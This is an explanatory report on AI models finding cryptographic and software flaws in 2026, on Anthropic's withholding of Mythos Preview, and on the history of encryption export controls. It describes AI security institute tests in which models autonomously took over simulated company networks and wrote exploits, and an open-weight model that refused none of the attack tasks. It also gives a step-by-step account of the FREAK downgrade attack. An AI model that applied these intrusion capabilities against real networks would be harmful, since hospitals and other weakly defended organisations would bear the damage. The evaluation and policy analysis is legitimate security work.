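By July 2026, AI models were finding weaknesses in post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was still considering, and another on a shortened version of AES. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic coordinated publication with HAWK's developers and gave governments and industry advance copies. Neither attack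 affected a system in use, so publishing them put hardly anyone at risk, and NIST learned of HAWK's weakness before anyone would have had to replace it.

The next results concerned standards that were already in wide use. On 16 November Anthropic shared a set of findings by an internal Claude model with several cryptographers. They assessed the findings as the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, and Anthropic published four papers on 30 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concentrates on a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. If n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks stays the same, the cost of the attack grows roughly as

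n^(O(log n))

Cryptographers had expected the computation required to grow much faster. A simplified comparison, ignoring constants, is n^(log₂ n) against 2ⁿ. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the computation from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ steps under the first formula, and from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² under the second.

The real attack has such enormous constants that CIRG estimated it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, vastly more than older attacks need. The attack also benefits from a larger n, but the stronger versions of both standards keep n at 256 and add blocks instead.

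CIRG still expected researchers to improve the attack soon. It recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and combine methods based on different mathematics. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a Trail of Bits guide, advised existing users to do nothing yet, because a mistake in a hurried change was a greater risk than the attack. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

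*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes rumours that built up during the two weeks of secrecy, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. But the delay also meant that an outside assessment was ready when the papers came out. CIRG asked AI companies to also report which systems their models had failed to break, and how much effort had gone into the attempts. Much of the evidence that a method is strong comes from failed attacks, which companies have little commercial reason to publish.

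### The unpublished discoveries

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery the agencies had referred to was new and valid and concerned algorithms other than those in the lattice papers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that the discovery was unrelated to the lattice work. While testing unreleased models, their researchers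 had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates.

Outsiders soon guessed which algorithms were involved. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred on the day of the announcement that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. The NSA had told operators to look for these curves in their systems, but accepted a 384-bit curve and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. The list alone is weak evidence, because the NSA had never approved any of the listed methods for the operators' networks, as Matishak and Martin note. Valsorda also relied on the urgency of the advice and on the NSA's sudden acceptance of a hybrid method it had previously recommended against.

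Later reports support this guess. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness is in elliptic curves, that Anthropic had known of it since at least October, and that OpenAI replicated it in November. If that is right, organisations that ignored the NSA's 2005 advice and stayed with RSA may be safer from this attack than those that followed it.

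The companies say they found the weaknesses separately. The word "replicated" could mean that OpenAI already knew there was something to find, which would make the case weaker evidence of rediscovery. Either way, a second company had the result within weeks, whereas differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how unevenly the information spread. Cloudflare's chief executive said that the company, which carries a large share of web traffic, had been briefed. Academic cryptographers mostly stayed silent, and Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. NIST's statement named no algorithm and seems to cover only the lattice papers. The Americans told the British agency about the discovery through classified channels.

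### What disclosure can do without a patch

| Case | The secret | Who knew | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | The technique, and why IBM chose its S-boxes | IBM and the NSA | About 16 years, until outsiders published the technique |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The number d | The NSA, if anyone | Still secret, but the danger was public six years before NIST acted |
| Lattice papers | The results and proofs | Anthropic, the review group and the US government | Two weeks from the start of outside review |
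| Discoveries of 2026 | The algorithms, the method and the dates | Anthropic, OpenAI, American and British agencies, and some companies | Since at least October, and officials had still not named the algorithms in early December |

When an encryption algorithm is weak, the case for withholding the method of attack is much stronger than the case for withholding the algorithm's name. Even if users cannot patch the algorithm, knowing which one is weak lets them stop using it for their most sensitive messages, avoid buying equipment that depends on it, and decide which systems to replace first. Publishing the attack helps them less directly. It would let cryptographers check what resources the attack requires and whether the recommended stopgaps share the weakness, but it would also give hostile governments a way to read traffic they have already recorded.

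The NSA's guidance let Valsorda make a good guess at the name within hours. An official could argue that the name is also valuable to an attacker, since a rival with a good AI model may need only to know where to look, but after Valsorda's guess, keeping it secret mostly hurt people who could not interpret the guidance. Cloudflare's chief executive advised assuming that RSA was affected too, and Soghoian worries that panic will cause rushed upgrades and outages.

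Hybrid encryption limits the damage for some users. About 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, typically together with an older algorithm, and an attacker has to break both to read a recorded message. If the older algorithm uses a weak elliptic curve, the message depends on ML-KEM alone, so the lattice papers matter to these users even though the two discoveries are unrelated. Recorded messages that were encrypted without ML-KEM have no second layer, and it is too late to add one.

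Secrecy also gives only a head start. Someone who finds an ordinary flaw may have to keep quiet for a few weeks until there is a patch, but the last American migration deadline is in 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. Few other organisations are likely to be that fast, and a secret shared by two companies and two governments will probably not last until the rest have finished.

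The NSA apparently wants more control over such discoveries. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources as saying that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the agency's request. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Early notice would give officials time to prepare advice before an attack became public, but it would also go to an agency that breaks codes and may prefer some weak encryption to stay in use.

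Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The pause may also keep American companies from testing the 384-bit curve and the larger RSA keys that the NSA now recommends as stopgaps.

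## What happened when AI developers withheld models that can find vulnerabilities?

AI developers withheld models from the public years before any model could weaken encryption. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any opening with fluent text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released a small version and withheld the full one. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure.

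The analogy was loose. A researcher who keeps quiet about the flaw in Ferry, the invented file-transfer program, gives its maker time to write a patch, but nobody could write a patch against fake news. Researchers used the delay to work on detectors for machine-written text, though these protect only people who run them and believe the results.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in steps and the full model in November 2019. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never appeared. Since they didn't appear even after the full release, the forecast was probably wrong, and the delay deserves little credit. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because others could easily replicate the model, but that it might set a precedent. For seven years, developers mostly didn't follow it, and instead tested their models,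 added safeguards and released them. Anthropic later revived the practice of withholding models. Its co-founder Jack Clark had defended GPT-2's staged release before Congress as OpenAI's policy director.

### What Mythos Preview could do

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it.

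The model could also write exploits, which used to be the slow part. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

Those figures come from the company that sells the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

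AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial plant, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones and three of ten on Cooling Tower, according to AISI results quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

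These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no security staff or defensive software, the model was not penalized for setting off an alarm, and AISI gave it a way into the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Who received it, and on what terms

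Anthropic started with eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and the bank JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not name most of these organisations. All participants could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source code. Once Anthropic's free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated.

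Farmer and Venema had set a date for SATAN's public release, but Anthropic set none for Mythos Preview. The company said it would release models of this class only once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous uses.

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

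On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The US government partly constrained Anthropic's choices. In the spring, Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* mentioned reports that the Trump administration was fighting a plan to add 70 organisations. The government went further in June with an export order.

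By early May, Just Security reports, at least one group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Kevin Mitnick's theft of SATAN is a parallel, but someone who copies a scanner has it for good. Mythos runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control, so they can cut off an intruder once they notice one. They could not do this if a thief copied the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A wider programme is fairer but harder to guard, because every new partner and supplier gives intruders another possible way in.

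### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI limited high-risk cyber uses in the public versions of its models instead of withholding the models entirely. Vetted security professionals can use versions with fewer restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

This approach lets a small company use a strong model on the day it comes out. But it relies on software to tell attackers from defenders, and both may ask the model to find flaws in the same code. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to do this. Withholding a model avoids the problem by denying access to nearly everyone.

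The release of GPT-5.5 is the closest thing to a test of whether Anthropic needed to be so careful. According to Epoch AI, a research group, sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. The two models were close on some tests. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 completed one of them, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts, as the first version of Mythos Preview had. But Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits. On a set of 898 real flaws, it exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120.

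The public release of a model nearly as capable as the withheld one did not cause a disaster, and neither did the release of SATAN. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, because OpenAI's restrictions may have stopped some attackers, and others may have needed months to learn how to use it.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In October it opened a verification programme with three levels of access, and security teams apply for the level that fits their work. Glasswing members moved into one of these levels. Qualifying professionals can now apply for a model that six months earlier was available only to organisations Anthropic had picked.

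### What access did for the chosen firms

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, has made the most careful attempt so far to measure what Glasswing achieved. He collected about 177,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all from the CVE catalogue, and matched each to the company whose product had the flaw. He then compared 13 firms that had Mythos (the launch partners, Anthropic itself and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. The Chinese firms could not have joined Glasswing, because Anthropic's terms have barred companies under Chinese control since September 2025.

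The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a Glasswing firm went from 30 published flaws a month to 90, while a Chinese firm went from 10 to 15. The first tripled and the second grew by half, so access gets credit for the ratio between them, 3 ÷ 1.5, which is a doubling. Mosk estimated this for all the firms together, from October 2025 to September 2026, with an equation that in simplified form is

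log(1 + N) = F + M + β × A

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. F accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as size, and M accounts for anything that affected every firm in the same month. A is 1 if the firm had access to Mythos and 0 if not. Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2, so disclosures were about 120% higher than they would have been without access, or about 36 extra flaws per firm per month.

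The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and the number that a stranger could exploit over a network without an account about doubled. The typical time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not publishing a backlog of old reports.

The calculation assumes that without Mythos, both groups would have grown at the same rate. Mosk checked this and found no significant difference between the groups' trends before the partners got early access in March. Repeating the calculation with a false launch date a year earlier showed no effect, and leaving out any one Glasswing firm changed the estimate only modestly.

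But the Chinese firms also lacked other American models. The Glasswing firms could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from late April, for example, so some of the 120% rise may be due to that model. Mosk made a second comparison, with 26 large non-Chinese firms that could use GPT-5.5 but initially not Mythos, and estimated a rise of about 40%. This estimate covers only April and May, because some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June. The comparison with Chinese firms also showed a smaller effect in those two months. The true effect of Mythos alone could be well below 120%.

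The credits for finding the flaws also suggest that Mythos explains only part of the rise in published flaws. Before a typical Glasswing firm got access to Mythos, its own staff found about 4 of its published flaws per month. Afterwards they found 32 per month, which is the clearest sign that Mythos helped. But outside researchers, who had no access to it, roughly tripled their reports to the same firms, and flaws with a known in-house finder account for only about a third of the total rise. Many of those outside researchers were presumably using public models.

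### Whether repairs slowed down

Mosk found no sign that repairs slowed for the flaws he could follow, though one would expect each repair to take longer if a firm found twice as many flaws with the same number of programmers. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, records when it reports each one to the maker and when the maker fixes it. In its records, Glasswing firms took no longer than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to users, still typically shipped them within a day.

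These records leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed or published. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from all 13 firms, but Anthropic's partners found 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Some of those were in internal systems or cloud services and may never need a public entry. Others are probably waiting for a patch.

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

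### Where the outside researchers went

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had earned credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Those who specialised in Microsoft's or Apple's code now had to compete with in-house teams that had Mythos. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they seem to have switched to other software rather than given up.

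If that is right, the benefits spread a little beyond the chosen firms, since somebody who used to search Windows might now look at Ferry. But the effect is small. For the 981 people who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, it is about one fewer flaw there every two years. Mosk warns that part of the fall may continue a drift that began in 2025. Newcomers were also sending in so many reports that the Glasswing firms were not short of outside help.

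### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

Attackers also learn from every published flaw, so doubling the number of published flaws could have doubled the attacks. Mosk looked for each flaw in two lists of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, CISA's and a longer one from VulnCheck. The table shows how the exploited share of Glasswing firms' flaws changed after the launch, relative to each comparison group.

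| Share of flaws exploited | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | down 0.92 points from 1.42% | down 0.61 points from 1.64% (not significant) |
| Within three months | down 0.78 points from 1.73% (not significant) | down 1.24 points from 1.89% |
| Before publication | down 0.85 points from 1.20% | down 0.87 points from 1.42% |

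The first figure, a fall of about two thirds, could mislead. Before the launch, the 13 firms published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these within three months, or 1.7%. If the firms publish 830 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5 of them, the share drops to 0.8% even though no attack has been prevented. This is roughly what happened, as the number of exploited flaws did not change. The number that attackers were already using before publication also stayed the same, at about four a month.

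Mosk has good evidence against the fear that publishing more flaws would bring a matching rise in attacks, but no evidence that Glasswing stopped attacks. Such evidence may still emerge, because attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's zero-days before April. With so few cases, the study could detect a doubling of attacks but would miss a moderate rise or fall.

The comparison with Chinese firms is particularly fragile here. Attackers exploited only eight of those firms' flaws within three months of publication. Many of the Chinese firms' flaws are in cheap routers, and the first evidence that attackers have exploited one typically appears 175 days after publication, compared with the same day for a flaw in a Glasswing firm's product. Mosk treats the fall in the share of flaws exploited as suggestive, not established.

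The public record also can't show whether anybody installed the patches. If Microsoft fixes a flaw that Mythos found, Mosk's data count it as disclosed, whether or not a hospital's technicians update their machines. If they don't, a flaw that would have stayed secret for years is now public and still unpatched on the hospital's network. The data also cover a period when most attackers had nothing as good as Mythos. An attacker who later gets a comparable model can study the year's patches and look for machines without them.

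### How long the head start lasted

Among closed models, which people can use only through the developer, Anthropic's lead lasted weeks. GPT-5.5 was close behind in April, and by July four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, though their developers could still monitor and ban users. Defenders had more to fear from open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model without being monitored.

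In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with two Chinese open-weight ones, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The open models performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help write exploits.

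The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that month. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on the same simulated network as the other models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Model | Release | Who could use it | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The public | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | Chosen organisations | 22 | 3 of 10 |
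| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Anyone, as a download | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Anyone, as a download | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and it never managed to run code of its own choosing. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The security firm Irregular found a similar limit in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where the model kept track of long attacks far better than GLM-5.2 but solved nothing in the firm's hardest set.

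The next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up on simulated attacks. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026).

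Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. So about seven months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, anyone could download a model that attacked networks at least roughly as well as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot had one after four or five months.

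The head start in finding new flaws may have lasted longer, since simulated networks mostly test whether a model can use weaknesses that the builders planted. Kimi K3's poor results on Chrome in July also suggest this. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on an index that combines several tests. A combined score can hide a longer delay in the hardest skill, or a shorter one in a skill that criminals need more, such as breaking into a badly run network.

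Price matters too. AISI calculated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker willing to target any hospital can try dozens of networks for the price of one attempt with Claude.

Defenders did not finish their repairs in those seven months. Large firms published and fixed many more flaws than usual, but open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, even by EconoTimes' higher count. Anthropic may not have heard about every repair, but many of the flaws that Mythos had found were probably still unpatched when Moonshot published its weights.

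### The people outside the programme

Just Security says the losers from the arrangement were schools, hospitals and utilities, which often cannot afford good defences. They might respond by moving everything to a few large cloud companies with early access to the best models. That could make them safer, but it would leave a handful of firms responsible for everyone's security.

Allied governments were also unhappy. Most of the first partners were American, and European officials asked why a private American company should make decisions that affected their national security. China and Russia had more reason to worry, since their companies were barred and had to assume that others might use such models against them. Mosk likens the restriction to an export control that a private company sets for itself. He argues that if developers keep releasing their best models this way, a country's access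 to those models will limit how safe its software can be.

The argument against giving everyone access in April is that criminals would have had it too. Anthropic wanted the makers of the most widely used software to find flaws in it before attackers had similar tools, though it never claimed it could keep such abilities scarce. In May it said that nobody yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. Hospitals could benefit without using Mythos themselves. If Microsoft found and fixed a flaw in Windows, the patch went to hospitals in Europe as well as America, and to Windows users in China.

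This is a good defence of starting with Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, because so many people run their code. It is weaker for people who depend on obscure software. Suppose Ferry's maker is a 30-person firm in Portugal. It was not on Anthropic's list, so nobody used Mythos to search Ferry for vulnerabilities. The hospitals that use Ferry gained nothing from the delay except the chance that one of Mosk's displaced researchers would examine it. A longer delay would have helped them only if Anthropic had used it to bring in many more small firms.

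Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. The programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement about it, though he expected that Anthropic's caution was justified in this case. Through Glasswing, Anthropic also gave access to large customers who would later pay for the model. But a policy can be sensible even if a company also has commercial reasons for it, and AISI's tests at least confirmed that the model's abilities were real.

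The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro ended the head start and removed much of the inequality. Ferry's maker can now download a strong model and search its own code without permission, as can a ministry in Paris or a router company in Shenzhen. Criminals can search the same code. The maker has the advantage of knowing how Ferry works, but it still needs someone to tell real flaws from false alarms, and its customers still have to install the patch.

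## Did export controls on encryption, hacking software and AI models work?

In June 2026, two months after Anthropic began choosing who could use Mythos Preview, the US government imposed an export control ordering the company to deny all foreigners access to two newer models. Export controls often require a licence, which is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most trade needs no licence, but governments require one for weapons and for listed goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools that can shape missile parts. Licensing works fairly well for machine tools because they are heavy and few firms make them. Software is harder to control because anyone with a copy can make another.

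American export controls also cover some transfers within the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a security firm in Boston shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, that counts as an export to Brazil. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

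Governments have used export controls for different purposes. In the 1990s American officials controlled encryption so they could continue reading foreign messages. In 2013 about forty governments agreed to control hacking software, chiefly to keep spyware from repressive regimes. The stated aim of the 2026 order was to keep two AI models away from foreign military intelligence.

### PGP and the printed book

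Until 1996 the United States listed encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. A company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. From 1992 the government readily approved exports of mass-market products with keys of up to 40 bits.

Netscape sold its web browser in an American version with 128-bit keys and an export version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying keys on about 250 computers. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many possible values.

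In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. A friend posted it online in the United States, and it soon spread abroad. The Customs Service began a criminal investigation in 1993. Exporting a munition without a licence carried up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or explaining why.

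By then his supporters had found a legal way to export PGP. The rules controlled software on a disk but not in a printed book. In 1994 the State Department had told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, but not a disk containing the source code printed in it. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them. The control created many hours of work for these volunteers, but did not hinder anyone willing to use the copies already abroad.

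### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. Officials told him that he did and would also have to register as an arms dealer. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

He argued that source code is a language in which programmers explain ideas to one another, so the First Amendment protects it as speech. A rule that makes someone get an official's permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow. The government replied that it was controlling what the code did. Whatever ideas it expresses, source code needs only a routine conversion to become a working program that encrypts messages.

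A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one. The panel objected that the licensing rules set no firm time limits and allowed no meaningful review by a judge. The full court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a binding appeals ruling. In April 2000, another appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech, in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio. Junger had complained that the rules kept him from teaching encryption to foreign students, which counted as an export even in his own classroom.

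### The liberalisation

Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) describe in *Doomed to Repeat History?* how the Clinton administration gradually loosened export controls on encryption. At first, it let companies export stronger encryption if they agreed to keep copies of customers' keys, which police and spies could demand. Companies and campaigners fought this condition, and the administration eventually abandoned it.

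| Date | Longest key in an ordinary exported product |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits |
| End of 1996 | 56 bits, if the company promised to build in a way to recover keys |
| End of 1998 | 56 bits, with no promise |
| January 2000 | Any length in retail products, after one technical review and outside seven embargoed countries |

The 2000 rule also let people post encryption source code on the internet as long as they notified the government. Several pressures led to the rule, and their effects are hard to separate. Bernstein was winning in court. According to Kehl and colleagues, experts had been projecting billions of dollars in lost sales since the mid-1990s, and evidence was growing that foreign-made encryption was readily available. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers.

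### What the controls delayed

Defenders of the controls thought they could succeed without stopping everyone from getting strong encryption. An intelligence agency gains a great deal if most foreigners use the weak encryption that came with their software, even if a few careful people download PGP. By that standard the controls had some success. For most of the 1990s, the standard browser outside North America used keys that a student could find in an afternoon. In 1996 Lotus got permission to export a version of its Notes office software with 64-bit keys, but only by making 24 of those bits readable to the NSA, which then had to search for only the other 40.

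That same year a committee of the National Research Council, most of whose members had received classified briefings, recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them. Outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence the extra years produced, because the government has never published an account. The controls did little against the people who worried spies most, because a terrorist group or foreign ministry that knew it was a target had good reason to look for stronger encryption than a free browser offered.

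The benefits of ending the controls are also easy to exaggerate. Kehl and colleagues credit widely available encryption with making online banking, medical records and much else possible. They name two foundational technologies, SSL and SSH, but programmers created both in 1995, while the controls were in force, and SSH came from Finland. Bernstein himself has questioned a similar claim about Amazon. On the cr.yp.to blog (2024), he asks why encryption rules should explain the shop's growth when customers plainly liked its prices and deliveries. Cost and indifference had also slowed encryption, and half of all web pages still travelled unencrypted in early 2017, 17 years after the liberalisation.

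### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

The controls also did unintended harm. Makers of American web servers built in weak "export-grade" encryption methods alongside the strong ones because the servers had to work with foreign browsers. When the rules changed in 2000, few people removed the weak methods. They seemed harmless because a modern browser and server would always agree on a strong one.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. It concerned RSA, in which a server publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the key for the session. The export rules had limited this number to 512 bits, and by 2015 it took about $100 of rented computing and less than a day to split one that size. The attack worked as follows:

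1. The victim's browser asks the server for a connection with strong RSA.
2. The attacker, sitting between them on a café's wireless network for instance, changes the request to ask for export-grade RSA.
3. The server still supports it and answers with a 512-bit number.
4. The browser never asked for a weak number, but because of a programming mistake it accepts one.
5. The attacker, who has already split the number, reads and alters everything that follows. Many servers reused the same number for weeks, so one day's work was enough.

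More than a third of websites with trusted certificates, including the NSA's, would have sent the weak number. Browsers from Apple, Google and others contained the mistake.

Logjam followed in May and used a similar trick against a different method, Diffie–Hellman, in which both sides start from a shared public prime. The flaw was in the protocol's design, so even browsers without programming mistakes were exposed. About 8% of the million most popular websites still supported the export version, and most of those used one of a few standard primes. After a week of calculations for the most common prime, the researchers could break a connection that used it in about a minute.

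Nobody has publicly documented a large attack that used either flaw. The export controls were also not the only cause, since administrators could have switched off the old methods at any time in 15 years. But the methods existed only because of the controls, and they exposed Americans, even though the controls had never restricted encryption used within the United States.

### Spyware and the Wassenaar Arrangement

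The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among some forty countries to control exports of a shared list of weapons and dual-use goods. It has no legal force, so each member puts the list into its own law. In December 2013 the members added entries for "intrusion software".

After the Egyptian uprising of 2011, protesters found an offer for a spying program called FinFisher in the offices of the security police. Researchers later found FinFisher on the computers of Bahraini activists, and a rival product from the Italian company Hacking Team on those of journalists and dissidents in Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. European governments had few rules that applied to such software. In 2012 Britain told FinFisher's seller that it needed a licence, but only because the spyware contained encryption, which the earlier controls covered. The discoveries and the lack of suitable rules led Britain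 to propose the new entries on intrusion software.

The definition of intrusion software covered software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also extracts data, changes data or makes a program run outside instructions. An ordinary exploit fits this definition. The drafters tried to avoid controlling exploits by listing only the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. But "technology" in these rules includes know-how, such as the explanations in finders' reports of how to exploit a flaw.

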